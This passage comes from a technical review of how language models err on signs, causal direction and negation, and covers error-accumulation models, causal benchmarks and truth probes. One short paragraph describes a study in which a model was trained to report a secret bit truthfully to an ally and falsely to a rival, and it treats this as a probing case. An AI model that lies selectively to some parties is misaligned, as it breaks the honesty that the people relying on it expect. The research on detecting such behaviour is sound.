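In the first, small errors add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, consider tasks in which each step needs only a few of the earlier tokens, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. A model's attention to those tokens is never perfectly precise, so every token it should ignore adds a little noise to the hidden state. Similar tokens add similar noise, which builds up in place of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. With further assumptions about how the noise is distributed, this gives

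accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here c is the length of the task, r reflects the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. For q = 2 the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table below uses an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column shows the prediction if each step fails independently, with the failure rate set so that the two predictions agree at length 100.

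| Length of task | Accumulated noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with eight tasks, three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. A good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers adjusted r and q for each model and task and did not examine the models' hidden states. A version in which the noise partly cancels fitted about as well.

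The determinant results fit this account. A full expansion has 6 signed products for a 3×3 matrix and 24 for a 4×4. If each sign had the same independent chance of being wrong, the number of answers with a sign error could rise at most fourfold. It rose from 5 to 84, almost seventeenfold. Five is a small baseline, and larger matrices may also require kinds of bookkeeping that small ones don't. Still, independent slips alone can't easily explain the increase.

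In the second account, a model contains both sound and faulty mechanisms, and an error occurs when the faulty ones influence the output more than the sound ones do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found evidence for this in four open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They gave the models seven kinds of problem that need many steps, such as multiplying long numbers. One or two types of mistake caused most of the failures. In a task with 50 successive actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name, which resembles the retrieval failures behind role swaps.

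When a model made such a mistake, there was often still support for the right answer inside the model, but some attention heads suppressed it and strengthened the wrong answer. Switching off just one of these heads often restored the right answer.

This is compatible with the sign study, in which switching off single attention heads hardly affected the sign, because that study tested heads only in late layers. The harmful heads that Li and colleagues describe are mostly in early and middle layers, where they process information that later heads turn into an answer. The two studies agree rather well on the later heads, as both found that right and wrong answers share many of the components that write them. In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues analysed, six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing wrong answers were also among the top ten for correct answers. An obvious next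 experiment is to switch off early heads in determinant errors, which could show whether a faulty head makes the model lose its place in the alternating pattern.

Neither account fully explains the sign errors. Raju and Netrapalli assume noise that is equally likely to push toward plus or minus, which doesn't explain why there are twice as many minus errors as plus errors. A fixed bias toward minus explains the imbalance in some models, but not why errors increase so steeply with the size of the matrix. The accounts are compatible, because accumulated noise could weaken the correct mechanism until a fixed bias determines the sign.

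Adding irrelevant text to a solution without changing the number of signs could separate the effect of accumulation from that of a fixed preference for minus. Accumulation should cause more errors in the longer version. With a fixed preference alone, the error rate should not change with length, but it should be higher where the correct sign is plus.

### What a repair would need

Weakening the preference for minus in every solution would not fix the problem, because correct answers depend on it too. A useful edit would have to act only where the sign is wrong, which requires finding those places first. For the errors they studied, Li and colleagues switched off a harmful head whenever the model seemed uncertain about its next token. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 6.8 percentage points over seven tasks. When they gave the method the exact locations of the errors,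 accuracy rose by about 20 points, from 41.7% to 61.3%. Uncertainty would be a poor guide to Phi-4's wrong signs, which lead by as much as 17.8 logits.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* proposes a small amount of extra training on only the late layers that write the sign, followed by the same tests on correct answers. It also proposes looking for a direction in the model's activations that separates incorrect minus signs from correct ones. If the information about where the model is in the calculation is already missing when those layers act, training them alone can't restore it, and the search would have to include earlier layers.

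Changing the method doesn't reliably help either. Agarwal and colleagues told five models to use Gaussian elimination, which needs far fewer steps and avoids the alternating sign pattern, on 5×5 determinants they had previously got wrong. The models solved only 9 of 174 (seven by Mistral-Large) because they soon made mistakes with fractions and carried them through the remaining steps. For calculations like these, it is safer to have the model write code or to check its result with an algebra program.

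## Can models tell cause from effect, and a positive effect from a negative one?

Researchers check models' causal claims against diagrams and findings from published studies, because no algebra program can check them. Models usually get the direction and sign right when the text states the relation or the relation is familiar. They do much worse when they have only the names of two variables, or when the setting changes the usual effect.

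### Causal links in real papers

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, built a benchmark from 292 open-access papers on subjects from engineering to health care. Each paper contains a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Economics students copied the arrows into text. When a second annotator recopied 37 of the diagrams, the two versions differed on 27 of the 879 arrows, but never in an arrow's direction.

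Ten models had to reconstruct the diagram in each paper from the paper's text, with the diagram and explicit references to it removed. The only other information they received was the number of variables the diagram should contain. An eleventh model, DeepSeek v3.2, compared the reconstructions with the original diagrams. Missing links were far more common than reversed ones, as the results for these six models show.

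| Model | Original links missed | Matched links reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | about 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | about 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | about 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | about 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | about 4% |

Saklad and colleagues report a lower reversal rate than the table does, at most about 1.1% of matched links, but their breakdown suggests that this is a share of all the links a model proposed. Of the links Claude Opus 4.5 proposed, 33.2% matched the diagram, made up of 32.2% in the right direction and 0.9% reversed. Dividing 0.9 by 33.2 gives the 3% in the table.

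The text of one benchmark paper, on livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains, describes land and climate as the fundamental conditions for farming, and the paper's diagram shows rainfall, sunshine and arable land each affecting grain output. DeepSeek R1 missed all three links but reversed none of them. It left rainfall and sunshine out of its diagram, although it had mentioned rainfall in its reasoning, and it linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain.

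Claude Opus 4.5 recovered only about half of the links even when the researchers gave it the name of every variable.

The low reversal rate may not hold for explanations that a model writes from memory. The benchmark's papers often state which way a relation runs, and models scored about twice as high on papers that mention most of the diagram's variables as on those that mention the fewest. Direction is also scored only for the links a model finds, and the links it misses may be the ones whose direction is hardest to work out. The benchmark doesn't test signs, because it records the source and target of each link but not whether the source raises or lowers the target.

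### Asking about one pair at a time

When models have no text to read, they accept many causal links stated in reverse. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters whether one variable directly causes another. They took the variables from six published causal graphs and asked about every pair in both orders, about 2.5 million questions in total. The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100.

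Suppose that exposure to a virus causes infection and infection causes a positive test. The right answer to both "Does infection directly cause exposure?" and "Does exposure directly cause a positive test?" is no. The first question reverses a real link, and the second skips a step, because exposure leads to a positive test only through infection.

| Pair in the question | Models answered yes | Wrong yes answers with confidence of 80 or more |
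|---|---|---|
| Reversed link | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Indirect link | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Any other unlinked pair | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models favoured the right direction, accepting on average between 43% and 83% of the true links, depending on the graph and model size. But their stated confidence did not help identify the errors. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. Both are below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to come with more confidence than right ones.

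Each order was a separate question, so a model that accepted a reversed link had not necessarily reversed it. It could have said yes to both orders, which is over-reversal, or only to the false one. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often each happened. Some answers counted as errors may also be defensible, because the people who drew the reference graphs had to decide which links to include.

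In a follow-up, four of the models had to choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". This prevents a model from accepting both directions, but it didn't reliably produce better graphs. Llama-3.3-70B found an average of 8% of the true links across four of the graphs when it judged each direction separately, and 80% when it had to choose. But it also proposed links almost everywhere, including for 91% of the unlinked pairs in the largest graph, which has 186 variables with code-like names.

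### Does the order of mention matter?

In the forced choice on the largest graph, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B missed every true link that ran from the second variable in the question to the first. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the order of the pair, but caution that the two directions were not equally common among the true links.

The same habit could cause direction errors when a model reads a story. In "The pump stopped. The fuse had blown," the effect comes before the cause, so a reader who assumed that events appear in causal order would conclude that the stopped pump blew the fuse. Kumar and colleagues' questions contain no stories, and the benchmark of real papers doesn't vary the order in which a text presents events, so neither tests for this error.

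A direct test would describe the same events in both orders, with the causal relation unchanged, and count how often the model's answer followed the order of the sentences. Invented devices would be better for this test, because a model could answer correctly from familiarity alone if the example were a common one, such as a blown fuse stopping a pump.

### The sign of an effect in economics

Economists often find that the same policy has different effects in different places, so their findings are a good way to test whether models can tell a positive effect from a negative one. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical studies for *EconCausal*, and have since tested newer models. The studies first appeared as working papers of the US National Bureau of Economic Research and later in eight leading economics and finance journals.

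Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and one of four labels. The label is "plus" for a statistically significant increase, "minus" for a significant decrease, "none" for no significant effect, and "mixed" if the effect differs between groups or analyses. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings, and three other models filtered them. Economics professors checked 206 findings and judged the sign at least mostly correct in 97.6% of them.

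The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model reads the setting, the cause and the outcome, and predicts the label. A setting might be a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession.

The second task adds an example from another study. For instance, the model is told that higher subsidies increased insurance uptake in a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province, and has to predict the effect of subsidies in a different insurance scheme. In 124 of the 415 pairs, the two studies had different labels.

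In the third task, the researchers replaced the example's label with a false one without telling the model. For instance, they might label the Jiangxi experiment as showing that subsidies reduced uptake.

The table gives accuracy for 11 of the 19 models. None of the leading models of late 2026 is among them.

| Model | Task 1, economics | Task 1, finance | Task 2, all pairs | Task 2, labels differ | Task 3 |
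|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 75.0% | 80.2% | 61.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 76.2% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.9% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 41.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.9% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 42.7% | 59.8% |
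| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63.8% | 61.4% | 77.8% | 37.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.9% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 13.7% | 28.9% |
| Average of all 19 | 69.0% | 67.5% | 74.8% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

The overall score on the second task overstates how well most models do. A program that copied the example's label would score 70.1%, only about five points below the average. It would be wrong on every pair where the labels differ, so the column for those pairs is more informative.

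These scores also count errors other than sign errors. A model that answers "plus" when the study found no significant effect is wrong, but it has not mistaken a decrease for an increase. On the first task in economics, the models got 80% of the "plus" findings and 66% of the "minus" findings right, but only 18% of the "none" findings and 14% of the "mixed" ones. They tend to claim a definite effect where the study reported none, so the share of answers with a sign error is smaller than the overall error rate.

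The higher score for "plus" is the opposite of the pattern in calculations, so the tendency toward minus that some models show in those calculations is probably not a general preference for negative answers.

### When familiarity gives the wrong answer

A model can score well on such tests by remembering how two things are usually related. Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from 273 questions and left only the cause and the outcome. The models still averaged 68.0%, compared with 73.6% when they had the description. In a separate test, GPT-4o had the option to answer "unknown" when the setting was missing, but it did so less than 10% of the time.

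Answering from familiarity works unless the setting changes the effect. The next table shows average accuracy on the same targets when models are given no example, a finding on an unrelated subject, or the related finding from the second task.

| Target | No example | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the related study (291) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Different label (124) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

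Adding an unrelated finding lowers accuracy by about four points in both rows, probably because it distracts the models. Adding the related finding raises accuracy when the labels agree and lowers it when they differ, so the models are using its sign. For the 50 pairs in which one study found an increase and the other a decrease, adding the related finding lowered accuracy by 17 points.

The example strengthens an existing tendency. When the related study's label differed from the correct one, the models gave the related study's label in 44% of answers after seeing that study and, according to the published error rates, in about 28% without seeing it. Many of these wrong answers presumably reflect the models' general priors about such relations. GPT-4 failed in a similar way on the redefined relations in ConvRe.

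The third task shows how much the sign itself influences models' predictions. The researchers gave every question three times, changing only the false label on the example. In 49% of cases, the model's prediction changed at least once. A prediction based only on the new setting should not have changed. But a model has no way to detect that the label is false, and following a reported result is often sensible, so the failure is in assuming that the result carries over to the new setting.

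More reasoning didn't fix this. In tests on 100 questions, GPT-5 models improved when their reasoning effort went from minimal to low. But raising it from low to high, or turning on reasoning in Claude Haiku, lowered accuracy on the third task by an average of 9.7 points, and agreement with the false labels rose by the same amount. When five models explained their answers, the most common fault in wrong answers to the second task was transferring the example's result without qualification, which appeared in 26% of them. In about 10%, the explanation didn't match the label, so some of those models may have reasoned to one sign and written another.

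Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, scoring 80.6% where the labels differ. Many of the studies may have been in its training data. When Lee and colleagues gave it the setting, cause and outcome of 68 findings, it named the paper, an author and the journal for 78% of them, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. On 101 new pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025, its accuracy on the second task fell from 90.6% to 82.2%.

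On the other hand, Gemini was no more accurate on the papers it could identify than on the others. This is weak evidence against memorization, because there were only about 15 papers it couldn't identify, and a model may have memorized a finding without its source. Gemini's 82% on the newer papers still beats most of the other models, so memorization probably doesn't fully explain its accuracy.

### Questions with a known answer and questions in dispute

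Insulin is known to lower blood glucose, but whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is unsettled, because the effect varies and economists disagree about which mechanism dominates. EconCausal can score answers to disputed questions like this because it counts as correct what a particular study reported about a particular setting. However, a reader who has only a short description may have good reasons to predict something else.

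Three economists tried ten questions from each task. On the first task in economics, they averaged 36%, while the commercial models averaged 56% on the same questions. On the second task, they scored 47% where the labels differed, against 36% for the models. On the third task, they scored only 23%, against 50% for the models, and their agreement was 33% on the five questions that all three answered. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that some of the questions can't be settled from the information given, so a wrong answer to one of those is poor evidence of faulty causal reasoning.

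In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) separated out the findings on which schools of thought disagree. They asked four language models what sign a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect for every finding. The expected signs differed for 1,056 of the 10,490 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them. A finding counts as contested here because the two viewpoints predict different signs, not because a survey showed that economists disagree.

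The 20 models in this study were less accurate on the contested findings. The commercial models averaged 60.8% on these and 74.5% on the rest, while the open models averaged 51.7% and 63.8%. Only a tenth of the findings are contested, so at these rates they account for about one in seven of the commercial models' errors. Most errors occur on findings where the two viewpoints imply the same sign.

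The study then tested whether the errors favored one side. In 878 of the contested findings, the actual result matched either the interventionist or the free-market expectation. The commercial models were right on 72.5% of the findings that matched the interventionist expectation and 64.1% of those that matched the free-market one. For the open models, the figures were 66.1% and 51.9%. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the result matched the interventionist expectation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when it matched the free-market one.

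These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the interventionist expectation was correct in 57.7% of the findings. A model that knew nothing about any finding and picked the interventionist answer at random 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the findings that support intervention and 42.3% of those that support markets. That is a gap of about 15 points, even though the model would pick the interventionist answer only as often as it is correct.

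A second measure in the study avoids this problem:

lean = 100 × (errors toward intervention − errors toward markets) / all errors.

The imaginary model would make about 214 errors in each direction, so its lean would be zero. The real models' lean averaged +2.3 in the commercial group, or about two more interventionist errors than free-market ones in every 100 errors, and +7.3 in the open group. The highest value the researchers highlight is +16.9, for Qwen 3-8B. Most models therefore lean toward intervention, but the commercial ones only slightly.

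The size of the gap varies by subject, from 20 points in health care to 1 point in trade. It was still 9.5 points after Lee and colleagues matched the two kinds of findings for difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Some of the gap appears before chat training and grows afterwards. In Qwen 3-8B, it was 9.9 points in the version without chat training and 20.3 points in the finished model. The newest models in the study show smaller gaps or none, which suggests that developers' training choices matter. The developers of the commercial models don't publish enough detail to identify which choices those are.

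Graders of technical explanations need a separate category for disputed signs, in which the best answer states the conditions under which each sign holds or reports the disagreement. Models' 14% score on "mixed" economic findings suggests that they do this poorly. Counting a confident answer to a disputed question as an ordinary sign error mixes factual mistakes with differences of judgment in the same score.

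### Inferring direction from likelihoods

A test can rule out the effect of familiarity by removing the meaning of the words. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, using pairs of event sequences, such as the alarms from two parts of a telephone network during one outage. They replaced each event with an arbitrary symbol so that a model couldn't use prior knowledge of alarms.

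The method doesn't ask the model which sequence is the cause. It measures how probable the model finds the symbols when X comes first and when Y comes first:

score(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y | X)

score(Y → X) = −log P(Y) − log P(X | Y).

The method selects the causal direction with the lower total score, on the idea that an effect is easier to predict from its cause than a cause is from its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X alone scores 40 and Y given X adds 10, for a total of 50. If Y alone scores 38 and X given Y adds 20, the total is 58, so the method selects X as the cause.

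Prasad and colleagues define their score as the probability that X caused Y, rather than the probability that both occurred, but they estimate it from ordinary token probabilities. If those probabilities were exact, the scores for the two causal directions would be equal, by the same identity that lets a model and its mirror image have equal losses. The method can work only because a language model's estimates are inconsistent. The model may predict the text "X then Y" better than "Y then X", or the reverse.

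The researchers had to replace the symbols at random up to 1,111 times and average the scores, so that the result didn't depend on which letters they chose. They also had to repeat each sequence once, which gave the model a second chance to detect its pattern.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,450 artificial pairs of sequences in which a simple machine had generated Y from X, or X from Y. With both adjustments, the small model Llama-3.2-3B found the right direction 92% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% for the shortest sequences and at least 97% for those longer than about 128 symbols. Without the random symbols, it scored between 49% and 62%, depending on length. When the researchers instead asked chat versions of Llama which sequence was the cause, even the one with 70 billion parameters scored only about 50%.

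Results on real data were weaker. The researchers took 49 pairs of measurements from computer systems, such as processor use and network traffic, and converted them into sequences of events. The method's accuracy ranged from 61% to 78% across four systems and was about 71% overall. The paper's running text gives a slightly different range, 56% to 81%. Three standard statistical methods, which had the full measurements, scored between 34% and 57%. Many of the 49 pairs share a measurement with another pair, so they amount to fewer than 49 independent tests.

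The method assumes a direct causal link and always picks one of the two directions, so it can't detect when two sequences are unrelated or share a common cause. It also doesn't determine whether the effect is positive or negative. An engineer with logs from two linked modules could use it to judge which module's failure caused the other's, but it can't check a sentence such as "insulin raises blood glucose", which comes with no sequence of events.

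The contrast between 92% and 50% also does not prove that the models knew the direction and misreported it. The researchers' program, not the model, compared the two scores. A model answering in words has no built-in way to run both orders and compare them.

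## Does a model that states the wrong direction hold the right one inside?

A model that states the wrong direction sometimes holds the right one inside. When models matched a name with the wrong action, probes still found the right action in about a third of cases, and some models that misjudge negated statements carry the information needed to judge them correctly. The boldest claim about causal direction is weaker than it looks, because the probe behind it may detect a question's wording rather than what the evidence supports. The experiments used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most tested one-word answers given without reasoning first.

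### The claim

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) chose 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark that pairs each causal question with a short story. The evidence stated in these questions contradicts common sense, as in a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model they tested, a linear probe was at least 97% accurate at recovering the answer that the evidence supports. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time, and accuracy didn't improve with model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

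Ding and Zhang trained the probe on CLadder questions whose evidence agrees with common sense. Each question came in two versions, one asking whether C causes E and the other whether E causes C, which made 160 prompts. They recorded the language model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt and fitted the probe to these states, without changing the model. They then froze the probe and applied it to the questions that contradict common sense.

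A probe with thousands of weights can succeed by memorising, so the experiment also included control probes, trained with a random label for each combination of cause and effect. The control probes scored 64 to 69% on average, above 50% because 13 of the 31 combinations appeared in both the training and the test questions. The real probe scored about 30 points higher.

The table gives results for six of the nine models. The right answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of the questions.

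| Model | Probe correct | Yes/No correct | Model answered "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that models fall back on common sense in their stated answers, but a model that did this would get nearly every question wrong, because they picked questions on which common sense gives the wrong answer. Scores near 50% suggest that the answers had little to do with either common sense or the evidence. Two of the models in the table answered "Yes" every time. Qwen2.5-7B did hardly better on the questions whose evidence agrees with common sense, with 54% correct, so conflict between the two can't have been its main difficulty.

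### What the probe may be detecting

The probe's score and the models' answers seem to come from different sets of prompts. The probe scored 99.4%, which is 159 out of 160. No score out of 80 rounds to that figure, so the probe was probably tested on both versions of each of the 80 questions. It could then do well by detecting which version it was given. The random-label control can't rule this out, because it gave both versions of a question the same label.

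Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question, and they rest their claim on a more controlled test. It uses six kinds of question, with 24 examples of each, to distinguish a direct cause from a common cause and from mere correlation. In Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe was right on every example, but so were the models' Yes/No answers. The gap between probe and answers therefore disappeared in the test that controls best for wording. When the researchers left two of the six kinds out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

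Wording also affected other results in the study. Probes trained on one of five phrasings and tested on another averaged 67%, and some scored no better than guessing. On a second benchmark with invented words, the original probe scored 84 to 91% at layer 24 but only 51 to 61% at layer 16. The layer 24 result is the best evidence that the probe picks up something more general than CLadder's wording, although the researchers chose that layer after seeing the results.

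Even a perfectly accurate probe can have this problem. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Each type came from its own dataset, and accuracy fell to chance after they removed information about the dataset and the answer format from the hidden states. Accuracy had to fall, because labelling the examples by dataset gave the same groups as labelling them by type of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence that the model represents the three types differently, but it doesn't show that the model represents them alike.

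### Erasing, pushing and transplanting

Ding and Zhang also changed hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B to see whether the model uses the information. They found the direction V along which the states for paired questions differ most, then removed each state's component along V, much as the study of sign errors removed a layer's preference for minus. This made the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair almost identical. The difference between them, measured as KL divergence, fell by 96%. Erasing a random direction had no clear effect.

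This evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers intervened after the model's last layer, where the only remaining step is to convert the hidden state into logits. Removing the largest difference between two states at that point will make the predictions similar, whatever the difference means. When the researchers instead erased everything a linear probe could use to read the label, the difference fell by only 22%. The first erasure therefore probably removed mostly information other than the label.

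Pushing the hidden state along V did not correct the answers. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 51%, compared with 50% before the push. With 80 questions, the test could have missed a change of up to about ten points.

In one experiment, the researchers took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token. The new states came from questions that agreed with common sense and that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57%). States from random other questions corrected 31%, and putting a question's own state back corrected none.

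The transplant also took place after the last layer, so the model could only give the donor's answer. If the donor's answer was "Yes" and the recipient's correct answer was also "Yes", the transplant counted as a correction. The 57% therefore mainly reflects how often the two questions had the same answer. It isn't evidence that the right answer was already in the recipient's hidden state, because the transplant overwrote that state. A transplant in an earlier layer, with donors matched for whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", would be a better test.

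### Direction or sign?

These results concern different kinds of inversion. The probe and the erasure use pairs that swap cause and effect, which is a direction error, while the story in which smoking prevents lung cancer reverses a sign. Elsewhere, the paper describes pairs that replace "cause" with "prevent", or "vaccinated" with "not vaccinated". A probe that distinguishes "C causes E" from "E causes C" may still not distinguish whether C raises or lowers E, so its score isn't directly comparable to a Yes/No answer about a sign.

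The same ambiguity affects the results with richer answer formats. The table shows how often two models correctly answered the questions that contradict common sense.

| Answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No: is C a "real" cause of E? | 11% | 24% |
| Yes or No: did C cause E? | 26% | 69% |
| Write an arrow between C and E | 71% | 98% |
| Choose A (C → E) or B (E → C) | 99% | 100% |

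Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the models have the right direction and fail only when they have to express it as a Yes or No answer. But an arrow shows only which variable acts on the other. It runs from smoking to lung cancer whether smoking causes the disease or prevents it, so for such an item, common sense and the evidence lead to the same arrow.

Option A was also always the correct one. A fixed preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes, C causes E" and "No, C does not cause E". Shuffling the options would show how much this preference contributes.

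Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the "real cause" question from 11% to 79%, and the 14-billion-parameter version's from 10% to 74%. The researchers attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples conveyed. But the right answer was always "Yes", so anything that made the models say "Yes" more often would also have raised the score. Without such examples, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 11% and the larger model 20%, even when the researchers gave them back the correct arrow and asked them to put it into words.

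### Why truth probes can read negations backwards

Other studies train probes to tell true statements from false ones. Such a truth probe could in principle detect a sentence with the wrong sign, but it can label true statements false and false ones true when they contain "not". The four statements below show why.

| Statement | City belongs to country | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
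| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes | yes |

In the first two rows, a statement is true exactly when the city belongs to the country. A probe trained on such statements can't separate truth from association, and if it learns association, it gets the last two rows backwards. Detecting the "not" is easier than combining it with the fact. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes in the middle layers detected it perfectly, and they usually still worked when tested in another language.

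*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of this ambiguity. A model was given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and learned to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with a rival, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. A score below chance therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have detected little more than a copy of the input.

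Researchers separate truth from association by comparing average hidden states. Let t_A be the average for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Then

t_G = t_A + t_N and t_P = t_A − t_N.

The general direction t_G represents truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity direction t_P represents what reverses when "not" is added.

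Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state has one coordinate for truth and one for association. If association dominates, with t_A = (1, 3) and t_N = (1, −3), the dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8. Because it is negative, a probe pointing along t_A ranks negated statements backwards. If truth dominates, with t_A = (3, 1) and t_N = (3, −1), the dot product is +8 and the probe ranks them correctly. If the two coordinates are equally strong, the dot product is zero and the probe does no better than chance.

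*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports these stages across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and probes trained the same way worked on negated statements.

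*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the same reversal within a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. So even this small model had usable information about the truth of negated statements, but a probe trained only on affirmative ones usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

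Like negation, replacing a word with its opposite can reverse a probe's output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two forms, but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated in the same direction. A probe trained on sentences with "raises" might therefore misclassify sentences with "lowers" in some models, although this comparison didn't test causal verbs.

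### Where the results conflict

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes fail on negated statements because of flaws in the models. Earlier researchers had blamed the probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models.

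The choice of layer may explain part of this. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found truth and polarity about equally strong. A probe from a later layer might have worked on more topics. Bao and colleagues also set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. Capable models probably combine facts with negation more consistently, but a probe's failure at one layer doesn't show that a model never combines them.

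### Information that doesn't reach the answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right word the higher probability on 45 to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with at least 92% of the affirmative ones.

Yet adding "not" moved the models' preference toward the right word in 95 to 98% of cases. Suppose "frog" leads "mammal" by 4 logits without the "not" and by 1 logit with it. The model has responded to the negation, but "frog" is still ahead. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in later layers, which favours words associated with "amphibian". When they stopped that attention from drawing on the earlier text, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69%, though they chose the best layer for each model after seeing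 the results.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues. The test used negated statements about cities and asked for "True" or "False". Laubrock reports the results as d′, a measure of how well two groups separate, which converts to AUROC as

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC on negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
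|---|---|---|
| Probe, before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
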